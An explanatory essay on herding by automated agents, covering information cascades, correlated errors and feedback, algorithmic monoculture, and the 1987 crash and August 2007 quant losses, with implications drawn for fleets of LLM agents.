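# Herding by automated agents in markets, and what it implies for fleets of AI agents

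## What herding means and how it arises

Herding occurs when many decision-makers take the same action in the same period, whatever their reasons. Economists first studied it in people, such as investors, voters and diners choosing a restaurant. Programs now make many of the decisions in financial and housing markets, and three cases offer evidence on whether programs herd too.

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds (private pools that invest for wealthy clients) reported record losses. The losses were concentrated among funds that picked stocks by computer. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) suggest that one or more large funds sold in a hurry and that the resulting price moves pushed funds with similar holdings to sell too, though they admit their evidence is indirect.

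On 6 May 2010 the most heavily traded contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 5.1 percent in about 13 minutes and then rose 6.4 percent in the next 23. The fall followed a huge automated sell order. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) conclude in *The Flash Crash* that very fast trading programs did not cause the fall but made it worse.

Competing US landlords have set rents with software from one vendor, RealPage. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential data from rival landlords and helped align their prices. A federal court has since approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

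A newer worry concerns a different kind of program, the LLM agent, in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses and carries out actions such as trades, purchases or code changes. A fleet is many LLM agents running at once on the same or similar models, whether one company owns them all or thousands of strangers own one each. Two copies of one model, given the same input, will often make the same choice and the same mistake. This can happen even if their owners don't know of each other, just as the hedge funds of 2007 did not need to know who else held their stocks.

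Markets are also a convenient place to study herding because they keep detailed records. Kirilenko and colleagues had the time, price and account numbers for every trade in the contract. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) used simulated markets to study LLM agents, partly because an asset there has a true value against which to measure everyone's behaviour. It found that correlated behaviour that failed to correct prices increased with the models' capability, but prices came closer to the true value as LLM agents took a larger share of the trading.

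Comparing trading programs with LLM agents could still mislead. The selling program of May 2010 had one rule, to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price or time. An LLM agent, by contrast, can read the news and change its plan. The mechanism behind each market case therefore matters a good deal, and the word "herding" is too broad to identify it.

### Four causes of like action

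Copying is herding in which agents follow what others have done instead of their own information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, gives the example of patients waiting for a transplant, who sometimes refuse a good kidney because patients ahead of them in the queue refused it.

Agents can also act alike without seeing each other, because they respond to a common signal such as a price, a volatility figure or a news item. Suppose a thousand delivery firms use agents to plan routes, and a storm warning closes a mountain pass. All thousand agents send their trucks the long way round. Each agent would have made the same choice if the others weren't there, and the choice is probably right for each of them.

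Agents that use the same software or vendor share the rule that turns information into action. Two landlords who buy the same pricing program and enter similar buildings will get similar rents, and any flaw in the program will affect both. Monoculture is the usual term for many decision-makers relying on one model, algorithm or vendor. In practice, this cause and the previous one often occur together, because agents respond alike to a common signal only if their rules treat it in roughly the same way.

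The fourth cause is agents reacting to changes that others have made to a shared state, which is something agents both read and change by acting. For example, a few hundred agents might send requests to one server, each with an instruction to resend after two seconds of silence. If the server slows down, some agents resend, the extra requests slow it further, and agents that had been getting answers in time start resending too. A market price is also a shared state because selling lowers it, unlike a storm, which does not get worse when trucks avoid it. Whether such a loop dies out or keeps growing depends on how strongly the agents react to each unit of change.

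We can distinguish the causes of similar behavior by what would stop it. Hiding the agents' choices from one another would end copying, but the trucks would still take the long way round. Giving each landlord an independently written program would remove the shared flaw, though both might still raise rents when demand rises. Neither change would help the server, which needs agents to retry less or at different times.

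Real cases are rarely so easy to classify. When a price falls and a fund sells because its lender wants its money back, the fund is responding to a shared state. A trader who sells because the fall suggests that other sellers know something is doing something closer to copying, since the trader is using the price to infer their choices. People also conform to avoid punishment for deviating or to gain the advantage of using what everyone else uses, and fund managers may imitate each other to look competent to their employers. Such motives may well influence which agents a firm buys, but they explain much less about what the agents do from one second to the next.

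None of the four causes requires an agreement to act together. Parties to an agreement commit themselves, openly or by an understanding, to a course that each might not have chosen alone. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of an agreement, since two filling stations may raise their prices on the same morning because wholesale petrol went up overnight. An agreement can also lead parties to act differently, as when bidders at auctions arrange to take turns winning. Khandani and Lo write of a "coordinated deleveraging" in 2007 (deleveraging is the sale of positions to repay debt or cut risk), but the mechanism they propose needs only similar holdings and falling prices, with no contact between the funds. Kirilenko and colleagues likewise describe the trading algorithms of 2010 as unrelated.

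The rent case is harder to classify. The government's complaint alleged violations of Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*. Section 1 bans agreements in restraint of trade. Landlords who only ran the same program would be an example of shared software. But the Justice Department also alleged that landlords gave the program nonpublic data about their own business, and that competing managers exchanged sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted. Those allegations go beyond shared software, and similar rents could not prove them.

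### Why sensible agents copy a mistake

Copying has the most developed theory of the four causes. Surprisingly, the theory assumes that everyone acts rationally. Two 1992 papers independently reached its main result.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows there is a 51 percent chance that A is better and a 49 percent chance that B is. Each person also has a private hint, and all hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B. The one person whose hint favours A happens to arrive first and picks A. The second person infers that the first one's hint favoured A. Her own hint favours B, so the two cancel, and she goes by the 51 percent odds and picks A. She would have picked A whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she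 did. The same is true for everyone after that, so all 100 people eat at A, although the hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

If the second person had followed her own hint, the third would have known of one hint for each restaurant. His own hint favored B, so he would have gone there, and so would everyone after him. Her choice was reasonable for her, but it left the 98 people behind her worse off, an effect Banerjee calls the "herd externality".

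Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the phenomenon its usual name, an informational cascade. A cascade begins when an agent's action no longer depends on its private information. Later agents then learn nothing from that action, so they are in the cascade as well.

In a small example of herding, agents choose in turn between A and B, which are equally likely to be right at the start. Each agent has a private signal that is right two times in three, independently of the others, and sees all earlier choices but not the earlier signals. When the evidence is exactly balanced, an agent follows its own signal.

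The first agent follows its signal. The second does too, because if its signal disagrees with the first choice, the evidence is tied and it breaks the tie with its own signal. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two signals. Suppose both agents chose A and the third has a signal for B. It counts two signals against one and chooses A. The fourth agent knows that the third would have chosen A whatever its signal, so it ignores that choice. If its own signal is for B, it also counts two against one and chooses A. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nothing inside the model stops the cascade. If the first two agents choose differently, their signals cancel and the third chooses as if it were the first.

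So the first pair to agree determines the crowd's choice. Both members of a pair are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both are wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they split, and the outcome depends on the next pair. Among pairs that agree, the wrong ones make up (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5, so the crowd ends up wrong one time in five.

Copying does help, since an agent with no one to watch would be wrong one time in three. But the benefit stops growing almost at once, because the thousandth agent has no better evidence than the third. If 101 agents instead pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong about three times in ten thousand. There is also little time to step in, because the chance that ten agents have chosen without starting a cascade is (4/9)⁵, or less than 2 percent.

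How often the crowd is wrong depends partly on what agents do when their evidence is evenly balanced. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, they toss a coin. The third agent then cannot tell whether the second chose on evidence or by coin toss, and with the same signals as in the example here, the crowd is wrong two times in seven. In Banerjee's main model, as in the example, they follow their own signal, so later agents can learn more from their choices. Banerjee chose his rules for ties to keep herding to a minimum.

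A slightly better-informed leader can have the opposite effect. If the first agent's signal is slightly more accurate than the rest, and everyone knows it, a second agent whose own signal disagrees is no longer torn and defers to the first. The cascade then rests on a single signal, and the crowd is wrong nearly one time in three, hardly better than if each agent had used only its own signal.

Cascades are also fragile, unlike conformity that rests on punishment or habit. Even after a million agents have joined, a cascade still rests on the evidence of two signals. If a new public signal of the same quality points the other way, the next agent whose own signal also disagrees has evenly balanced evidence and departs from the crowd. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of small amounts of public information when private signals are right three times in four. With none, the crowd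 settles on the right answer 81 percent of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand agents raises this to 86 percent, and ten per thousand raise it to 98 percent.

The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites field experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals followed the mistaken actions of others instead of their own signals. But the model depends on conditions that markets often fail to meet. Agents must see others' choices without the reasons for them. If they could also see the signals, they would still end up acting alike, but on the right choice, so uniform behavior alone doesn't show that agents are wrong. The choice must also be coarse, such as yes or no. An agent that can pick any quantity will usually reveal its private signal through the amount, and later agents can learn from that.

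Markets most clearly violate the condition that one agent's choice doesn't affect the others' payoffs. Banerjee's restaurant example meets this condition because the restaurant never fills up. In a market, each purchase tends to raise the price for the next buyer, which discourages followers. Each sale lowers the value of what everyone else holds, which can force some of them to sell whether or not they have learned anything new.

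### Terms for the market cases

An investor who owns an asset has a long position in it and gains when its price rises. A short position gains when the price falls. To short a share, an investor usually borrows it, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. The funds at the centre of the 2007 losses held long positions in the stocks their formulas favoured and short positions in those they did not, so that gains and losses from a move in the whole market would roughly cancel out.

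The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, defines a futures contract as an agreement to buy or sell something for later delivery at a price fixed at the outset. Either party can get out early by taking an offsetting position. The E-mini, the contract that crashed in 2010, settles in cash instead of through delivery. Its value is $50 times the S&P 500 index, so one contract was worth a little over $50,000 at the time.

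Leverage means using borrowed money, or contracts with the same effect, to hold more assets than one's own money would buy. A fund with $100 of its own and $400 of loans can hold $500 of stock. If the stock falls 4 percent, the fund loses $20, a fifth of its own money.

Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb an order without a large change in price, and price impact is the change the order causes. An order to sell a hundred contracts barely moves the price when there are buyers waiting for thousands. If there are few buyers, the same order has to be filled at lower and lower bids.

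Much of a market's liquidity comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at prices they quote and try to hold little for long. High-frequency traders also hold little, but they use very fast programs to trade far more often. The boundary between the two is partly conventional. Kirilenko and colleagues found 195 accounts in the E-mini market that met their tests for trading a lot while holding little. They classed the 16 with the most trades as high-frequency traders and the other 179 as market makers, because the number of trades dropped sharply after the sixteenth account. In the three days before the crash, those 16 accounts made up 34 percent of the contract's trading volume.

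## Why similar agents do not average out

Averaging the guesses of 1,000 agents cancels much of their error when their mistakes are unrelated, because some agents guess too high and others too low. If the mistakes are even slightly correlated, part of the error remains no matter how many agents are added.

### The error that remains

Suppose each agent estimates tomorrow's demand for a product with some random error. The errors average zero over time, and their variance (the average squared error) is σ². The average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, which is 0 for unrelated agents and 1 for identical ones.

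With two agents, the sum of the misses has variance σ² + σ² + 2ρσ². The last term is there because related misses tend to be in the same direction. Averaging halves the sum, which divides its variance by four and leaves σ²(1+ρ)/2. Averaging two unrelated agents (ρ = 0) therefore halves the variance, while averaging two identical agents (ρ = 1) doesn't reduce it at all.

With N agents there are N variances of σ². Each agent also pairs with N−1 others, and each of these N(N−1) pairings adds ρσ². Dividing by N² gives:

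Variance of the average error = (Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²) / N² = σ²(1−ρ)/N + ρσ²

As N grows, σ²(1−ρ)/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. At ρ = 0.2, the variance of the average therefore never falls below a fifth of a single agent's variance. The formula covers only errors that vary. If every agent always guesses 5 percent too high, so does the average, whatever ρ is.

We can express this loss as an effective number of agents, which is the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance as the average of the N actual agents. The average of n independent agents has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives N/(1+(N−1)ρ). Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, trace the formula to a 1965 correction for clustered samples, such as survey answers from people who live on the same street.

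For 1,000 agents at ρ = 0.01, the effective number is 1,000/10.99, or about 91. At ρ = 0.2 it is 1,000/200.8, or about 5. The effective number stays below 1/ρ however large the fleet is. At ρ = 0.2, the first ten agents are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and the other 990 add less than 1.5.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found correlations this high between the mistakes language models made when judging which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from five small models had an average correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. Three far more accurate models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56, so their effective number was only about 1.4. The effective number describes only the variance of the average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

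Letting agents talk can make their answers more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave hard arithmetic problems to teams of 30 copies of a small model. When the copies saw one another's answers and revised their own, the final answers were about as varied as those of 1.8 independent agents. When each copy only rechecked its own work, they were about as varied as those of 6. This measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so less variety does not always mean less accuracy.

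### The same average, different days

Suppose 1,000 agents each fail on one day in a hundred, so that an average of 10 fail per day. If the failures are independent, the daily count usually stays near 10 and exceeds 25 less than once a century. If every failure has the same common cause, all 1,000 agents fail together on one day in a hundred and none fail on the other 99.

Testing the agents one at a time cannot reveal the difference, because each fails on one day in a hundred in both cases. Watching the whole fleet may not help much either. If a common cause makes the agents always fail together, there is a 74 percent chance that a month passes without a failure, which could make them look unusually reliable.

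The variance formula covers the cases in between. If an agent fails with probability p, σ² is p(1−p). The table gives the standard deviation of the daily number of failures, which is roughly how much a typical day's count differs from the average of 10.

| ρ | Effective number of agents | Standard deviation of daily failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 |

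Even these figures can mislead about the worst day, because very different patterns of failure can have the same ρ. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models agents that all share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise act independently. At ρ = 0.01, the fleet shares its outcome on one day in a hundred, and that outcome is failure on one in a hundred of those days, so all 1,000 agents fail together about once in 27 years.

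Now suppose instead that on half of all days no agent fails, and on the other half, perhaps because the work is harder, each agent fails with a probability of 2 percent. The average is still 10 failures a day and ρ is still about 0.01. But about 20 agents fail on a bad day, and the whole fleet practically never fails at once. An owner who knows only ρ cannot tell which of these fleets they have.

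Hossain and colleagues found that when their judges' errors came mostly from a small vulnerable group, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

Correlation does extra damage only if 1,000 failures on one day are worse than 1,000 failures spread over a hundred days. If each failure loses the owner $100 and has no other effect, the average loss is $1,000 a day whatever ρ is. But failures are often worse when they happen together. If ten route-planning agents fail, the office staff can plan those routes by hand, but they can't plan a thousand.

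### When agents react to changes they cause

Unlike in the cases so far, one agent's mistake can affect the others when they share a state, such as a market price. The feedback gain, g, is the further change that agents cause in reaction to each unit of change in that state. Suppose trading agents sell 500 shares for every $1 fall in the price, and every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by $1. A $1 fall then causes a further fall of 50 cents, so g is 0.5. That 50-cent fall causes another of 25 cents, and so on, for a total fall of $2.

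If each round is g times the size of the one before, a shock s grows to s + gs + g²s + …, which adds up to s/(1−g) when g is between 0 and 1. The shock doubles at g = 0.5 and grows fivefold at g = 0.8. At g = 1 every round adds the same amount, and above 1 each round adds more than the last, so in both cases the total has no finite limit.

Small increases in g matter most when g is already high. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the multiplier from 1.7 to 2, but going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 5 to 10. In the share example, g is proportional to the number of agents selling, so adding an eighth more agents to a fleet with a gain of 0.8 would double the damage from the same shock, even if each existing agent behaved as before.

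Agents can also calm a market. If they buy 500 shares for every $1 fall instead of selling them, g is −0.5 and the $1 fall shrinks to about 67 cents.

In practice g rarely stays constant. It falls as sellers run out of shares and bargain hunters step in, but it rises if worried buyers withdraw. The formula is therefore useful for telling whether a small shock will grow, but unreliable for predicting where a large one will stop.

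### Correlation and feedback together

Correlated errors can do harm without feedback. Suppose a thousand shops use agents that misread the same date format and order stock for the wrong month. The errors are almost perfectly correlated, but one shop's order doesn't make another's worse, so the damage is limited to a thousand wrong orders.

Feedback can make agents act alike even when their errors are uncorrelated. Agents from a hundred different developers, with no flaw in common, could still overload a server by resending requests when it slows down. One chance burst of traffic would be enough to start this, because the resent requests would slow the server further and trigger more of them. Highly correlated behavior during a crash is therefore weak evidence that the agents shared a model or a flaw beforehand.

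Correlated errors and feedback multiply each other's effects. Suppose the average error of 1,000 agents moves a price, and the agents then react to the move. Raising the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0 to 0.2 makes the typical first move about 14 times as large. A feedback gain of 0.8 makes the final move 5 times as large as the first. With both, the final move is typically about 71 times as large as the one independent agents would cause without feedback.

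At these values, reducing the gain g helps more than reducing the correlation ρ. Halving g to 0.4 would cut the final move by two-thirds, whereas halving ρ to 0.1 would cut it by about 30 percent. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), which estimates an effective number for AI financial advice, similarly separates the size of the shock from its spread.

One design choice can still raise both numbers, because g is the sum of all the agents' reactions. If half of them sell when the price falls and the other half buy the same amount, the reactions cancel and g is zero. Agents that share one rule for reacting to prices all trade in the same direction, so their reactions add up.

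### Why sensible owners end up with similar agents

A monoculture can form even when everyone chooses carefully. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available.

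An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Two firms are hiring from three applicants, two suitable and one not. Each firm's recruiter independently ranks the unsuitable applicant first 20 percent of the time, second 40 percent and last 40 percent. The algorithm is better than either recruiter because it never ranks the unsuitable applicant first, and ranks them second 55 percent of the time and last 45 percent. The recruiters and the algorithm all rank the two suitable applicants in random order.

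If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. One of them makes a bad hire whenever the unsuitable applicant is second, which happens 55 percent of the time.

If both firms use recruiters, the firm that hires first makes a bad hire 20 percent of the time. Otherwise it takes a suitable applicant, and the other firm must choose between the remaining two. The second firm then makes a bad hire if its recruiter ranked the unsuitable applicant first (20 percent) or second, just behind the applicant already hired (half of 40 percent), which adds up to 40 percent. The overall chance of a bad hire is 20 percent plus 80 percent of 40 percent, or 52 percent. The recruiters are individually worse but do better as a pair, because one can correct the other's list.

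Yet neither firm wants to keep its recruiter. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm with a recruiter makes a bad hire 30 percent of the time, averaged over hiring first and hiring second, and switching to the algorithm lowers that to 27.5 percent. If its rival uses a recruiter, switching lowers the firm's risk from 26 percent to 11 percent. So both firms switch, and each has a 27.5 percent risk of a bad hire, compared with 26 percent if both had kept their recruiters.

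Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first choice on either list must still be better on average than that list's second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Then, however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off, without any bug, attack or crisis.

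The harm from sharing an algorithm may be small. In one case with three applicants, Kleinberg and Raghavan put it at about 4 percent of the value of the people hired. In a case with three firms and four applicants, each firm gets a value of about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. A nearly perfect algorithm does no such harm, because the firms hire the best people. With some patterns of ranking error, sharing makes no difference or even helps.

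*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, for any number of firms, the best achievable total value is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses for itself. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that rankings tend to put any two applicants in the right order. Losing half the value would be serious, but that is the worst case. On this evidence, rare joint failures seem a better reason to worry about monoculture than slightly worse decisions every day.

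Banks can become alike even without a shared algorithm. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, shows that spreading risks makes each institution safer but makes it more likely that many fail together. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, work through Wagner's model of two banks. In a simple example, each bank owns one asset. The two assets' values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than 10, so each bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, and there is a 1 percent chance that both fail.

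Now each bank swaps half of its asset for half of the other's. A bank fails only if the two assets average less than 10, which happens 2 percent of the time. But the banks now own the same things, so when one fails, the other does too. The swap cuts each bank's risk of failure from 10 percent to 2 percent but doubles the risk that both fail, from 1 percent to 2 percent.

That could well be a good trade, because the expected number of failures drops from 0.2 to 0.04. With these numbers, the full swap is worse than no swap only if a joint failure adds more harm than 16 single failures would, on top of the harm from the two failures themselves.

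Still, a complete swap goes too far if joint failures do any extra harm. If each bank keeps 60 percent of its own asset and takes 40 percent of the other's, its own risk of failure rises only from 2 percent to 2.08 percent, while the risk of a joint failure falls by a sixth, from 2 percent to 1.67 percent. But neither bank has a reason to keep this modest difference between them, because a complete swap is slightly safer for it.

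Cadenas and colleagues object that banks and regulators usually judge danger by value at risk, the loss a bank should exceed only with a small, fixed probability. Diversification generally lowers this measure for each bank and for the two combined, so Cadenas and colleagues see no reason to discourage it. But value at risk leaves out any extra harm from both banks failing on the same day, which is the basis of Wagner's argument. If banks do manage themselves by this measure, they will probably become more alike.

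### When acting alike helps

In the variance formula, ρ is the correlation between agents' errors. Agents can act alike without making errors, as when they all send trucks around the closed mountain pass. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, which applies the formula to LLM traders, found that the traders' similarity improved prices when their common signal was right and did harm when it was wrong.

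Making agents different can also mean using worse ones. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, the three accurate judges from different companies had an effective number of only 1.4, but their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time. A mixed group of six strong and five weak judges had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time. In another test, on the safety of answers, the three judges were individually right only 71 percent of the time. Their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the mixed group.

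## Similar holdings and forced selling in 1987 and 2007

In October 1987 US stocks lost almost a third of their value in four trading days. Some of the heaviest selling came from a strategy called portfolio insurance, in which investors follow a computer model, selling shares as prices fall and buying them as prices rise. Pension funds used it to profit from a rising market while limiting their losses in a falling one.

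### A formula that sells as prices fall

In a simple version, an investor has $100 and never wants to have less than $80. The $20 difference is the cushion, and the rule is to keep three times the cushion in shares. So the investor holds $60 in shares and $40 in cash.

If share prices fall by 10 percent, the shares are worth $54, total wealth is $94 and the cushion is $14. Three times $14 is $42, so the investor must sell $12 of shares. After another 10 percent fall, the cushion is $9.80 and the investor must sell another $8.40. The holding shrinks as wealth gets closer to $80, which protects the investor.

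This works only if the investor can sell as prices fall. If prices dropped by more than a third before any sale, the loss on $60 of shares would exceed $20 and leave wealth below the floor. The investor also needs buyers. A single insured investor can find them easily, but when many investors follow similar rules, they all sell when prices fall, and their sales push prices down further.

The models of 1987 were more elaborate, because vendors derived them from the theory of stock options, but they traded in the same direction. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), or Brady commission, investigated the crash for President Reagan and found that an investor following a typical model would sell more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall. The investor in the example sells 12 of 54 shares, or 22 percent. Portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion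 of stock, roughly 2 or 3 percent of the US market.

The decline began after ordinary bad news on Wednesday 14 October, when the government reported a larger trade deficit than investors expected and members of Congress filed a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. As prices fell, portfolio insurers sold stock index futures worth $530 million on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. By the end of Friday the market was down about 10 percent. The task force calculated that, under their models, the insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion, but had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday.

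On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, fell 22.6 percent. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures that day. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of stock on the New York Stock Exchange, nearly a tenth of all trading there. These sales were still only a small fraction of what the insurers' formulas required.

Most insurers preferred futures because they were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate stocks. Their sales pushed the price of futures below the value of the stocks in the index. Arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, then bought the futures and sold the stocks. This spread the fall from the futures exchange in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York. Meanwhile, some trading firms could work out what the insurers still had to sell, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

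### The dispute over how much it mattered

Two estimates of the insurers' share of the selling may nearly agree, although their percentages differ widely. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms put it at over 40 percent of futures volume on 19 October, but that figure excludes floor traders who dealt for themselves. With those traders included, insurers sold 34,500 of the 162,000 contracts traded that day, or 21 percent. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, which draws on large traders' reports to the futures regulator, gives 12 to 24 percent of the selling in S&P 500 futures.

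A group's share of the selling doesn't show how far prices would have fallen without that group's sales. London's market was already down 10 percent by midday, before New York opened, although US mutual funds trying to get out early did some of the selling there.

The timing of portfolio insurers' sales on Monday shows that the size of those sales alone cannot explain the crash. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m. insurers sold futures worth about $1.3 billion, and the Dow fell 190 points. In the last hour and a half of futures trading they sold about half as much, yet the Dow fell almost 300 points before the close. By then the exchange's automated order system was running late and many arbitrageurs, who had been among the main buyers of futures, had stopped trading. Futures prices dropped far below stock prices, which scared off buyers of stocks too. With fewer buyers in both markets, each dollar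 of insurers' sales pushed prices down further.

People who had sold the strategy defended it. Executives at Wells Fargo, which ran portfolio insurance for clients, argued for decades that it was a scapegoat, according to an article in Financial History (2018). Rubinstein, a partner in a firm that sold it, found in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (1988) that most programs kept their clients above the promised minimum. Many did worse than expected, however, because they relied on low trading costs and prices that move without jumps, and the crash removed both. These findings defend the product's value to its buyers but don't address its effect on everyone else.

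Lehn summarises another view, held by the scholar Harris, that bad economic news set off the crash and the "misuse" of portfolio insurance made it worse. The sequence of events fits this view best. Portfolio insurers had no reason to sell until prices fell, but then they had to sell more than the market could easily absorb.

Some investors may also have misread the sales. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* quotes the economist Merton Miller, who reported a common belief that the public could not tell portfolio insurers' sales from sales by informed investors. If that belief is right, the insurers' mechanical selling also led other investors to copy them.

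### How quantitative funds came to own the same stocks

The funds that lost money in August 2007 had lenders and risk limits, which can make a fund sell as prices fall even if, like these funds, it has no formula for doing so.

A market-neutral quantitative fund ranks stocks by traits that have predicted returns in the past. Khandani and Lo used five well-known traits in a study released in 2008 and published in the *Journal of Financial Markets* in 2011. Three measure value by comparing a company's book value (its assets minus its debts), earnings or cash flow with its market price. The other two measure momentum, meaning how much the share price has risen over most of the past year and how much earnings have grown. For each trait, a simulated fund buys the top tenth of the ranking and shorts the bottom tenth in equal amounts.

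Such funds could easily end up with similar lists. They tested their ideas on the same historical prices and company accounts, so they found the same patterns, many of which academics had already published. Many funds also used one of a few commercial risk models, from vendors such as MSCI/BARRA, Northfield and APT, to decide how much of each stock to hold. Nobody outside the funds can say how much of the overlap came from the shared data and how much from the shared software.

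Success attracted money. In an earlier study, from 2007, Khandani and Lo found that the average stock-picking hedge fund in a large database grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007. As funds put more money into trading on the same patterns, the profits shrank. Before trading costs, a simple strategy they simulated earned an average of 1.38 percent a day in 1995 but only 0.13 percent in 2007.

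Crowding made the strategy less profitable. Funds usually respond to lower profits by borrowing more, which can keep up their returns but makes the strategy more dangerous. Khandani and Lo measure leverage as long positions plus short positions, divided by the fund's own capital. The simulated strategy would have needed leverage of nearly 9 to 1 by 2007 to earn what it had earned at 2 to 1 in 1998.

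Suppose a fund with $25 million of capital is long $100 million of stocks and short another $100 million, so its total positions are 8 times its capital. Its long positions then fall by 2 percent and its short positions rise by 1 percent. The fund loses $3 million, leaving it with $22 million of capital and positions of $98 million and $101 million. The ratio is now about 9 to 1. If its lender insists on 8 to 1, the fund can keep only $176 million of positions. To keep its long and short sides equal, it must sell $10 million of the stocks it owns and buy back $13 million of those it has shorted.

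A $3 million loss has thus forced $23 million of trades. These trades lower the prices of the stocks the fund owns and raise the prices of those it has sold short, so any other fund with the same holdings and short positions loses money. At a ratio of 4 to 1, the same positions and the same loss would have forced only $11 million of trades.

### August 2007 by date

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records. Instead they simulated trading strategies and looked for days when the results were strange.

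Each day, the strategy in the 2007 study bought stocks that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better, across more than 3,600 US companies. This is roughly what a market maker does, since it means buying what others are eager to sell. The strategy makes money when prices bounce back and loses when they keep moving in the same direction, as they tend to when somebody is selling a large portfolio over several days.

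The 2008 study added the five ranked portfolios and a much faster version of the daily strategy. Every five minutes, the faster version bought the 10% of stocks that had just done worst and shorted the 10% that had just done best. Khandani and Lo used records of about 805 million trades for this version, covering the 1,500 companies in a broad S&P index from July to September 2007.

The three value portfolios fell gradually from the start of July 2007, while the two momentum portfolios rose. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange was unusually heavy from the week of 23 July. It also became harder to trade without moving prices. Khandani and Lo estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a stock's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. That comparison depends heavily on the logarithmic formula they chose, so it is safer to conclude only that liquidity had fallen a lot.

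At about 10:45 a.m. on 1 August 2007, the portfolios based on book value and earnings suddenly dropped, while the other three gained a little. The disturbance was over by 11:30. Khandani and Lo interpret it as a short unwind, in which somebody closed a large set of positions.

On Monday 6 August, a longer unwind seems to have run from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. The five-minute strategy lost money across the whole set of stocks for the first time in the sample. The daily strategy still made a small profit that day, which helps explain why the 2007 study placed the start of the trouble on Tuesday.

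On 7 August, the price momentum and cash flow portfolios kept drifting down, and the daily strategy lost 1.16 percent even though the S&P 500 rose.

On 8 August 2007, losses spread to every group of stocks that Khandani and Lo examined, whether they sorted by size, industry or trait. The five-minute strategy lost an average of 0.19 percent per holding period, compared with 0.01 percent the day before. Khandani and Lo suggest that hedge funds acting as market makers withdrew their capital after losses on Monday and Tuesday. Unlike the exchange's official market makers, these funds had no duty to keep trading.

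**9 August.** The losses continued, and this time the S&P 500 fell too, by almost 3 percent.

Prices swung back on 10 August 2007. By the close on Monday 13 August, all five ranked portfolios were within 2 percent of their values on the morning of 8 August.

The table compares the returns of the daily strategy in the 2007 study, without extra borrowing and at 8-to-1 leverage, with the return on the S&P 500.

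| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Daily strategy | Daily strategy at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
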